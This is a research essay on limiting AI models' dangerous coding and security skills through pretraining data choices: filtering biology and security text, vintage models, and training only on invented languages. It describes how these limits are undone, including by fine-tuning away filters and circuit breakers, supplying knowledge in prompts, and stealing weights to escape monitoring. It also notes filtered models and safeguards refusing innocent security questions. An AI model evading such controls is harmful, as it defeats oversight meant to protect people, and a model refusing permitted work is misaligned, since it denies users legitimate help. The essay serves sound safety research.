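Before fine-tuning, the vintage models were far behind their twins in Python. After it, the vintage model fixed 78% as many issues as the twin, and the remaining difference may be chance. This doesn't show that leaving code out of pretraining matters little once good fine-tuning data exists, because the twin is a poor stand-in for a model that has read a lot of code. FineWeb contains some code, but it consists of web pages rather than software projects. The comparison therefore measures how much it helps to have read the modern web, not millions of program files.

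Models with code-rich pretraining did much better after the same kind of fine-tuning:

| Model | Parameters | Repair records | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.5 |
| talkie-web-coder | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 4 billion | 0 | 4.0 |
| mini-coder, from Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | about 400,000 | 18.6 |
| mini-coder, from Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | about 400,000 | 26.8 |
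| SWE-agent-LM, from Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 32 billion | 5,016 | 40.2 |

After training on 100,000 records, talkie-1930-coder performed about as well as a model a third of its size that was trained on none of them. The smallest mini-coder is about an eighth of talkie's size but fixed four times the share of issues. Dominguez-Olmedo trained it on four times as many records, which may explain part of the difference. *SWE-smith* reports the 40.2% in the last row for a model trained on about a twentieth as many records as talkie, so more records can't explain that result.

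These models differ in more than their exposure to code. The Qwen models learned from far more text of every kind, and the largest of them has more than twice as many parameters as talkie and was trained on records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger agent than Qwen 3 Coder. The two talkie models were also tested on 446 issues rather than the full 500. We therefore can't tell from the table how many points come from code alone, but 100,000 records were not enough to make up for everything that talkie's pretraining lacked.

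*Before They Can Solve* (2026) offers more evidence that pretraining still matters after further training. It proposes a way to judge base models before anyone spends money on turning them into agents. A base model usually can't operate tools reliably through a long session, so the method takes another agent's successful session, finds the first step that solves the task, and tests the base model at that point, with everything before it supplied as context. Across ten base models, the rankings closely matched the models' SWE-bench Verified scores after further training. If that training had erased the differences from pretraining, the early tests would have predicted very little. But a close match in rankings doesn't show how large those differences were or whether they came from code.

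The two talkie models' very low scores also make it hard to see any difference between them. Both fixed only about 5% of the issues, while the best agent listed on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page had reached 97% by September 2026. The few issues they fixed were most likely among the easiest, though the model cards don't list which ones. If many needed only a one-line change, the records alone might have taught enough to make it, whatever the model had read before. The gap could be wider on harder repairs, but neither model is good enough for the test to detect it.

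Still, the result is remarkable for the vintage model, which started with no knowledge of computers beyond what may have leaked into its training data. After training on roughly a billion tokens of repair records, it fixed about 20 real faults per run in established Python projects, with one attempt at each. Before that, its best Python consisted of one-line programs and altered examples. A model can evidently acquire some practical programming skill without pretraining on code. One that had read modern English and a large amount of code in an obscure language would probably learn at least as much from the same records, unless its habits from that language interfered.

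Such a model would also depend on the same kind of help, which for talkie was records of a skilled agent whose own model had learned Python in the usual way. talkie didn't work out for itself how to repair software, and its scores don't show how far it would have got with a manual, an interpreter and time to practise. The scores are still relevant to anyone who can obtain the records, and Dominguez-Olmedo has made the mini-coder set public.

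### Larger vintage models

A stronger pair of models would make the comparison more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September their announcement still described it as forthcoming, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought would be enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT.

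Other vintage models are smaller than talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and compares it with talkie and several models with 340 million to 3.3 billion parameters. *Chronologic* (September 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used talkie as its vintage model. There doesn't seem to be a published coding test of any vintage model larger than talkie. The model cards for the two fine-tuned agents seem to be the fullest published account of them.

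A better experiment could add a third model to the existing two. Researchers could pretrain it at talkie's size with plenty of code, then fine-tune all three on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 repair records. If the code-trained model's lead shrank steadily as the records increased, fine-tuning data would be making up for the missing code. If the lead stayed the same or grew, pretraining on code would have taught the model something that the others could not learn from the records. The test would need easier problems as well as SWE-bench Verified, so that differences between the weaker models could show up in their scores.

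## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

talkie couldn't program because its training text ended in 1930. A developer can produce a similar gap on purpose by removing one subject from modern text before pretraining. Of all the ways to limit a model's abilities through its training data, researchers have tested this one most, mainly on biology and medicine. Filtering removes subject matter, whereas changing the programming language removes only a form of expression and can leave every algorithm in place. Most of these experiments therefore don't involve transfer between languages, though one of them treats Lisp as a subject to remove.

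### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. One model's data was unfiltered, while the others had little text related to biological weapons. The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B drew up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. Documents with fewer than two of them pass.
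2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and judges whether they really concern dangerous biology or only share its vocabulary.

Looking up words takes little computing, and more than 90% of documents passed the first stage. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Another version used the classifier in the final stage only, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed a lot of harmless scientific text.

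The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

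The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it scored about 50% on the original test, only slightly better than always choosing the longest answer. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning a set of facts, but not that it would stop a strong model from carrying out a dangerous project.

### Resistance to further training, and its limit

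Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on the risky biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it, but this didn't restore any of the biology missing from the filtered models.

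This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing power required would deter few people. The researchers hope that good training data would be harder to get, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. There is much less reason to hope for this in programming, where good data is free. Roughly four times as many tokens of repair records were enough to teach talkie to fix some real bugs.

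Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract before each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right abstract may not need the model to read it. An agent that searches for itself would save that person more work.

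Earlier studies found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, how well filtering limits a model's hacking ability depends largely on whether hacking consists mostly of precise facts or of general skill.

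### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models' accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of their above-chance accuracy. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could reverse this modest effect.

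They also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still filter real data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the best of their methods at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining documents, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A small classifier trained on labelled examples worked better on its own. The researchers suspect that Claude's test results didn't carry over because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

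### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole magazine article about farming, even if only two of its sentences are about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered out only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

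The study's main measure is how much computing the filter wastes on the unwanted subject:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a document-filtered one with about 1/30 of the training compute, and as well as a token-filtered one with less than 1/7,000.

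The equivalent model would have only about 22 million parameters. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters, and dividing compute by 7,000 means dividing the parameters by about 84. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million parameters, so the exact figure may depend on extrapolating beyond the models they trained. The direction of the result is less doubtful, because the slowdown grew steadily with model size.

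Other tests also show that filtering removed most of the models' medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly lower than the unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in subjects further from medicine. On free-response health questions, they were correct between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model.

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure the work needed to restore the knowledge to a finished model, which is where an attacker would start. Such a model already knows English and biology. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a finished model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as those treated with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.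 Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. Both are useful gains, though unlearning is a weak defence.

The results also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it worsens performance on everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a filter that removed only biology articles from Wikipedia with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. It found that confining what the model learned about biology to a dedicated part of the network gave a better compromise than either filter.

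### Why security may be harder to separate

Suppose a website looks up visitors by name with this line of Python:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

The line builds a database command that includes whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more commands, the database may run those too. A lesson on secure programming has to explain this, or programmers won't understand why they should send the name separately from the command. Anyone who understands the lesson also understands the attack, so a filter can't remove the attack and keep the lesson.

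*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about professional cyber defence. Checking that a patch works, analysing a device's built-in software and detecting intruders share foundations with automated attacks on unknown flaws. Texts on defence and attack use the same vocabulary, code and reasoning.

A model can also do more in security than in biology without having memorised the facts. In a discussion of *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where Deep Ignorance's lead author presented the results, one commenter argued that a capable model could work out removed knowledge from general principles, using the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere. This applies to biology too, but testing a guess about a virus takes laboratory time, whereas a coding agent can run a program and see within seconds whether its idea worked. An agent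 with a search tool can also freely look up manuals and descriptions of known flaws, and the filtered biology models made good use of material in their prompts.

A more optimistic view is that attacking software takes specialised knowledge that most programmers never need. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a classifier for offensive security text seems easy to build. The classifier would exclude specific flaws and ways to exploit them, including every entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A model could learn to write safe database queries without the details of thousands of old flaws in other software.

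Recognising security text is feasible. *RedSage* (2026) describes a small classifier that picked such text out of a huge collection of web pages to train a model for security work. A developer could use the same classifier to remove the text instead. Telling attack from defence within that text is harder, and a filter that removed both would leave a model worse at writing secure code. O'Brien considers it "plausibly difficult" to remove offensive knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering, but had expected the same difficulty with biology.

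### Experiments with security text

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, included cybersecurity among four subjects that they removed from training data. Their main experiments used models with 800 million parameters and this mixture:

| Text | Tokens | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 13.4 billion | Always kept |
| Code other than Lisp | 2.4 billion | Always kept |
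| General scientific papers | 160 million | Always kept |
| Cybersecurity papers | 40 million | Removable |
| Virology papers | 40 million | Removable |
| Nuclear physics papers | 40 million | Removable |
| Lisp code | 40 million | Removable |

The researchers who developed GRAM compared it with filtering. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each subject the developer may want to remove. For example, training directs much of what the model learns about security into a security module, which the developer can later switch off. One training run therefore produces versions for different users, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each version.

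Their score, the compute ratio, is the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it predicts a subject as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results, and filtering had a ratio of 0.99 on the kept text. The researchers then hid half the labels in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering treated the unlabelled security papers as ordinary text, and its average ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Missing labels are a likely problem in security, where even experts may disagree about what counts as offensive.

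In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering removed more of the targeted knowledge as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

These numbers measure how well a model predicts research papers, including papers on networks, operating systems and cryptography, so they are weak evidence about hacking ability. The models' training data still included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code and whatever the web pages contained about security, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could find or exploit a flaw. The 0.85 and 0.60 are also averages over all four subjects, so they don't show how well knowledge of mainstream languages helps a model predict Lisp. The researchers warn that it may be impossible to cleanly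 separate abilities that overlap too much.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers a more direct sign of overlap. Its method marks hazardous text with a special token during further training, so that the model learns to treat that text differently. For biology, Wikipedia articles were enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For security, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents on harmless security topics to the 849 marked ones, because the model otherwise tended to refuse innocent questions. Their list of hazardous terms includes nmap and Burp Suite, which defenders routinely use to check their own systems, so a blocklist like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would catch a lot of defensive text along with the attacks.

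### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic's recent models give some idea of which security skills come with general programming ability. Anthropic tried to limit Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills, according to its April announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. It may not have done this by filtering training data. The efforts may have had some effect, since thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber skills. The next version, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when Anthropic switched off its safeguards.

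Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately gave Opus 5, which followed in July, no training focused on cybersecurity, but its cyber performance still rose as it became generally more capable. In tests on open-source software, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a model with much stronger cyber skills. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic likewise attributes the cyber skills of Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to general ability rather than targeted training.

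This pattern partly supports both views. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, so a model that is good at one will probably be good at the other. Building an exploit often means chaining several steps with little feedback, which may take more specialised practice. A commenter on O'Brien's post had already observed that models were better at spotting insecure code than at attacking it.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 isn't controlled, because the models may differ in much more than their security training. Filtering is also a stronger step than withholding special training, because it would remove ordinary security text from pretraining as well. A filter aimed at exploits might therefore widen the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. It would be much less likely to stop a model that programs well from noticing flaws, which also helps attackers.

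## Would training only on an unfamiliar language limit dangerous software capability?

A developer could replace the programming languages in the training data instead of filtering out a subject, so that a model learns to program without reading any code that runs on real systems. This would probably slow down people who can only send the model prompts, but would do little against anyone who can retrain it. Nobody appears to have trained such a model, so the evidence for and against the approach is indirect.

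In the version considered here, the developer pretrains a model on ordinary English prose and a large amount of code in a single invented language. The developer excludes code in mainstream languages from every stage of training, including tutorial samples, database queries and command-line instructions. Prose about computers stays in unless a separate filter removes it. The most similar published idea seems to be a 2024 forum proposal to train a scientific AI only on text translated into Sumerian, so that people would have to use it through a weaker model that translates only approved subjects.

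Thoroughly removing mainstream code from the training data would be hard. If only one token in 70,000 of a trillion-token collection were Python, the model would still read about 14 million tokens of it. Qwen 2.5 Coder learned to write MoonBit from about that much text.

### New spelling or new rules

An invented language can differ from Python in its spelling alone or in how its programs run. Here is a Python function for withdrawing money from an account:

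```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - amount
```

In a respelled language, the same function might look like this:

```
oru tavik(mel, sen) {
    dov mel ~ sen
}
```

Here `oru` defines a function, `dov` returns a result and `~` subtracts. Both versions of the function have the same two flaws. A customer can withdraw more than the balance, and withdrawing −50 adds 50 to the account. A model that understands the invented language could find both flaws without any training on Python.

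Other languages have alien rules of execution. Suppose a program is only a list of replacements, which the computer applies to a row of symbols until none of them fits. With numbers written as tally marks, one replacement is enough for subtraction:

```
|-|  becomes  -
```

In a language that works by replacing text, a program can subtract a withdrawal from a balance by repeatedly replacing `|-|` with `-`. For 5 − 2, `|||||-||` becomes `||||-|` and then `|||-`, which leaves three marks. Overdrafts are still possible, since 2 − 5 ends as `-|||`. But a withdrawal of −2 does nothing, because `|||||--||` doesn't contain `|-|`. A model trained on this language would learn little about variables or functions, and some common flaws would have no counterpart in the code it read.

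Training on a language with unfamiliar rules would therefore withhold more dangerous capability than training on a familiar language with new spelling, but it would also make the model worse at legitimate programming. In the experiments with esoteric languages, even strong models wrote little working Brainfuck by hand. A developer who wants a capable programming model has good reason to choose the respelled language, even though it withholds the least dangerous capability.

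The developer also has to decide what the programs in the invented language will do. No one uses the language, so the only practical way to get billions of tokens of varied code is to translate existing programs. If the translator just renames Python's functions for opening files or connecting to networks, the model still learns how real software uses files and networks. To withhold that knowledge, the developer would have to leave out programs that use these systems or replace the systems with imaginary ones. Either approach filters the training data by subject, which would work the same way if the remaining code were in Python.

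### Four parts of dangerous software capability

The effect of the restriction depends on which abilities an attacker would need from the model. It helps to separate four of them.

| Part | What it involves | What the restriction would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Program reasoning | Working out what a program does and how it could go wrong | Little with new spelling, possibly much more with alien rules |
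| Fluency in the target language | Reading and writing the languages that real systems run on | Nearly all of it at first |
| Knowledge of real systems and their flaws | Knowing how browsers, operating systems and networks behave and where they tend to fail | Whatever appears only in code, but not what people explain in prose |
| Persistence over long tasks | Planning, tracking results and recovering from mistakes over many steps | Probably little, if the developer trains the model on long tasks in the invented language |

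AI companies divide dangerous software capability in roughly similar ways. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, tests security knowledge separately from the ability to find and exploit flaws in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reviews past attacks that did severe harm. Each required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. Discovering an exploit draws on program reasoning, fluency and system knowledge, while automation and consistency depend heavily on persistence.

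AI models have quickly become more persistent. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In April 2026, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks.

It's uncertain how much of this ability a model could learn in an invented language and use elsewhere. Breaking a job into steps doesn't depend on a language's keywords, so that skill might transfer. But reinforcement learning in one programming language did little to improve Llama 3.1's performance in others. That experiment used short contest problems, so the result could be different for long tasks. An agent trained entirely on imaginary systems would also have no practice with real command lines.

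### Where security skill comes from

Training a model only on an unfamiliar language would leave much of its general programming ability in place, especially if that language differs from a mainstream one mainly in spelling. If security skill comes mainly from general ability, the restriction would leave its source intact. A developer could keep using ordinary programming languages if the skill instead comes from special training, because omitting that training would be enough.

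Anthropic's recent models are the best evidence that general ability goes a long way. The company gave Opus 5 no targeted security training, and Quartz reports that it had made the same choice for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Even so, the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 show a large improvement over Opus 4.8 with the safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
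|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: share of targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits over all runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had targeted security training, yet Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine rose from almost none to 99. Both tests gave the models known flaws, so the increase came from building exploits rather than finding new bugs. These results weaken one possible explanation for the gap in complete exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which is that exploitation takes special practice.

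Mythos 5 still has a clear lead in these tests. In another exploit test, Opus 5 came close to it when both had two hours per target, but fell behind when they had six. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's difficulty in chaining exploits partly to the decision to avoid security training. However, the AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 in long simulated network attacks. That version completed one simulation in 8 of 10 attempts. These results conflict on whether Opus 5 lacks persistence, and it isn't clear how much security training Mythos 5 received.

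A model that wasn't trained on security tasks may still have read about security. Opus 5 learned from public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed security material from all of these sources. General training may have made the model better at using security knowledge it already had.

There is more disagreement about how Mythos Preview gained its security skill. Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities*, quotes Anthropic as describing that skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. The quote doesn't rule out such training, since general coding practice could include some security problems.

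Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that most of the model's improvement came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Such tasks suit the method because a program can check whether an attack worked. This is an outsider's guess, without direct evidence of how Anthropic trained the model.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute took this as a sign that attack skills increasingly arise as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy.

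OpenAI did train an earlier model for security. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company describes it as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. If that training was responsible for the model's security gains, the largest ones should have been in finding flaws. The results look different:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
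| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Longer attack scenarios solved at least once in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Irregular, an outside security company, used different agent software for the two models, so its figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's launch post shows a rise from 67.4% to 77.6% on security competition problems, but its system card reports no material change on the professional-level set.

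Still, the clearest gains were in long operations. OpenAI's tests of general ability showed a similar pattern, with scores rising from 64.0% to 77.3% in command-line work but only from 56.4% to 56.8% in software repair. Better tool use may therefore have contributed as much to the model's security skill as the special training did.

All of these models were trained on enormous amounts of mainstream code, so the evidence covers transfer from general programming to security within familiar languages, but not transfer from an unfamiliar language. It does suggest that withholding security practice isn't enough by itself to keep a strong programming model from becoming good at security.

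### The case for the restriction

If OpenAI is right that severe attacks have required several skills at once, a restriction doesn't need to weaken all of them, because an attack on a real system can fail when one is missing. For example, a model might reason well about programs and keep working for hours but be unable to attack a browser because it can't read the browser's code or predict how its memory behaves.

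System knowledge is the hardest part to replace with a short manual. C, for example, leaves many memory checks to the programmer, and mistakes in them cause flaws that can't occur in the same form in a language that checks every access automatically. Anthropic's tests on open-source software and Chrome's JavaScript engine largely involve memory errors of this kind. A model trained only on code in an invented language with automatic checks would have no examples of these errors to learn from.

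Research on specialised security models suggests that general training leaves gaps. *MiST* (2026) adds a stage of security training between pretraining and the final tuning. The resulting models did substantially better on public security tests than the models they started from. *MiST* argues that general training doesn't necessarily meet the needs of security work, partly because good security text is scarce. If models trained on ordinary code still have gaps, a model trained without it should have larger ones.

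The restriction would also mean more work for people who use the model through a company's service, because they would have to supply documentation, examples or translated code for each task. This material takes up space in the prompt and introduces mistakes. The company might also notice it, since a long Python manual in a request to a model meant for another language is an obvious reason to look more closely.

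Finally, the restriction could make filtering more effective. Recognising mainstream code is easier than telling attack from defence in security text, because a program can look for syntax without judging anyone's purpose. If a filter misses an article about a serious flaw, the article's sample code may be less useful to a model that can't read C. Developers might also be able to keep more defensive prose in a restricted model's training data, which would reduce one of the main drawbacks of filtering. No one has tested the restriction and filtering together, so the extra benefit is hypothetical.

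### Leaks, translators and fine-tuning

Much of the knowledge this restriction is meant to withhold is also available in English. Textbooks explain how memory works, manuals describe how operating systems behave, and security reports explain software flaws. A model could learn from these that C doesn't check array bounds, and combine this with its skill at finding errors in the unfamiliar language.

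A developer could also filter out that prose, and knowledge from descriptions alone is probably less reliable than knowledge from code. But the more the plan depends on filtering prose, the less the choice of programming language contributes to limiting dangerous capability.

A strong agent may be able to make up for not knowing about a particular flaw by experimenting. One of OpenAI's simulated attacks required GPT-5.3-Codex to use a flaw from 2025, which the designers had expected it to look up on the web. Without web access, the model found and exploited the flaw by testing the service directly. A model trained only on an unfamiliar language would have a harder time, since GPT-5.3-Codex already knew a great deal about networks and how such services usually work.

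A second problem is that customers want software that runs on their systems, so the developer would have to translate the model's programs into a mainstream language. For the model to repair existing software, the developer would also need a translator from mainstream languages into the unfamiliar one. A user with access to both translators would have something close to an ordinary coding agent.

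The developer could keep the translators private and refuse to translate programs that affect networks or other people's computers. These controls would work best for a model with a narrow job, such as designing algorithms whose results people check. They would be less practical for general software development, where harmless programs constantly use networks and files. If the invented language were only a respelling of a mainstream one, an outsider could also write a translator from its manual, because each construct would have a direct equivalent. Existing software would be much harder to translate into a language with alien rules, but translating out of that language could still be easy, as it is from Brainfuck to C.

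Anyone who has the weights of a model trained only on an unfamiliar language can train it on mainstream code and then add security training. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the score of Qwen 3.5, an open model, on a test based on real software flaws by 28.5 percentage points, to 58.1%. Qwen 3.5 had already learned mainstream languages, so a restricted model would first need training in them.

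Training the restricted model on mainstream languages would take resources, and its long training on an unfamiliar language might make its weights harder to change. The restriction would therefore delay attackers somewhat, which could be useful if defenders are about to fix many flaws. But an attacker who can train models could instead download a capable, free model that already knows mainstream languages. That would be a better starting point unless the restricted model were far stronger in other ways.

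### Who would find the restriction hardest to overcome?

The restriction would affect users differently depending on what they can add to the model.

| User | What the user can add | Likely effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Has prompts only | Manuals, examples and pieces of code | Largest, especially on big projects and unfamiliar systems |
| Has tools | An interpreter, stored files, web search and perhaps a translator | Smaller, and probably smallest for the strongest models |
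| Holds the weights | Further training, as well as all of the above | A delay that depends on data and computing |

The Cangjie results suggest that a user who can only prompt the model could use a short reference sheet on a mainstream language to restore simple programming ability, but not knowledge of real libraries and systems. A user can also make up for some of the persistence a model lacks. OpenAI reports that a security engineer asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to analyse a flaw in React, a popular web framework, in a single attempt and did not succeed. He then prompted it over many rounds, and this work led to the disclosure of three further vulnerabilities. A skilled user could probably help a restricted model in similar ways, but would also need less help from it.

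Tools could quickly weaken this limit, at least for strong models. Just as GPT-5.4 used Python to generate Brainfuck, a restricted agent could use its invented language to build a translator into Python. That would be easier than writing a generator for Brainfuck, because Python has more built-in features. It is much less certain whether the agent could also learn to understand large existing programs.

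Companies already have other ways to limit what people can do with a model they can only prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong security safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. For Opus 5, Anthropic monitors the model's internal activity for signs of harmful security work and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which either blocks or allows it. Anthropic can adjust these limits without retraining the main model. It chose to let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code because this helps programmers fix them.

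These safeguards can also block harmless requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that it temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to get around the safeguards while it worked to block fewer harmless requests. A restriction in the training data wouldn't depend on recognising each harmful request, so it could still offer some protection when a safeguard fails. But someone who steals the weights can escape monitoring and train the restriction away. The language restriction is therefore most effective against users a company can already control by other means.

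### Measuring the cost of recovery

How long the delay lasts depends on how much mainstream code the restricted model needs to catch up. One way to express this is a ratio, which I'll call the recovery cost:

recovery cost = mainstream data the restricted model needs to reach a given score / mainstream data an untrained model needs to reach the same score

"Untrained" here means untrained in code. The comparison model should have the same design as the restricted model and be trained on the same prose, but on no programs in any language. A model starting from random weights would also have to learn English, so using it for comparison would overstate the restricted model's head start.

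A ratio near 0 means that practice in the invented language taught most of the needed skill, so the restricted model can recover with little further training. A ratio of 1 means that the practice didn't help, and a ratio above 1 means that habits from the invented language slowed recovery. It is better for safety if recovery takes more training.

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. They are not estimates.

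| Score to reach | Tokens needed with no earlier code | Needed after respelled code | Recovery cost | Needed after code with alien rules | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on basic Python problems | 2 billion | 40 million | 0.02 | 1 billion | 0.5 |
| 30% on repairs to real software | 50 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.05 | 40 billion | 0.8 |
| 20% on finding flaws in real software | 100 billion | 30 billion | 0.3 | 110 billion | 1.1 |

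On basic problems, the model trained on the respelled language needs 40 million tokens instead of 2 billion, or 2% as many, because it already knows how to program and only has to learn Python's notation. For finding flaws, that percentage is 15 times as high, because the model also has to learn how real systems behave. In this invented case, the restriction would hold back security skill much more than ordinary programming.

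The model trained on alien rules needs extensive retraining for every kind of task. This could simply mean that it learned little about programming that is useful elsewhere, even if it looks safer. To find out, researchers would also need to measure how well each model programs in its own invented language.

The ratio doesn't show whether recovery is affordable. If pretraining used a trillion tokens, another 30 billion would add 3% to the training, which many organisations could pay for. Even a ratio of 1 would offer little protection if an untrained model needed only 100 million tokens. Researchers should therefore report the number of tokens and the computing required along with the ratio.

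There isn't yet enough real data to fill in any row of the table. talkie fixed about 4.5% of software issues after training on roughly 1.3 billion tokens of repair records, which gives a rough denominator for a very low target. There is no matching numerator from a model that first learned an invented language. The MoonBit and Cangjie studies measure transfer in the opposite direction, testing how quickly models that know mainstream languages learn rare ones.

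To measure the recovery cost, researchers could pretrain models of the same size on the same prose, adding no code, respelled code or code with alien rules. They would then train each on increasing amounts of Python and test it along the way. Several other measurements are also missing:

- how much each model can do with a manual and an interpreter, before any training on mainstream code
- how the recovery cost changes when a filter also removes prose about computers and security
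- whether program repair and the detection of flaws recover at the same rate, which researchers could test safely with faults planted in isolated practice software
- whether larger models need more or less mainstream data to recover

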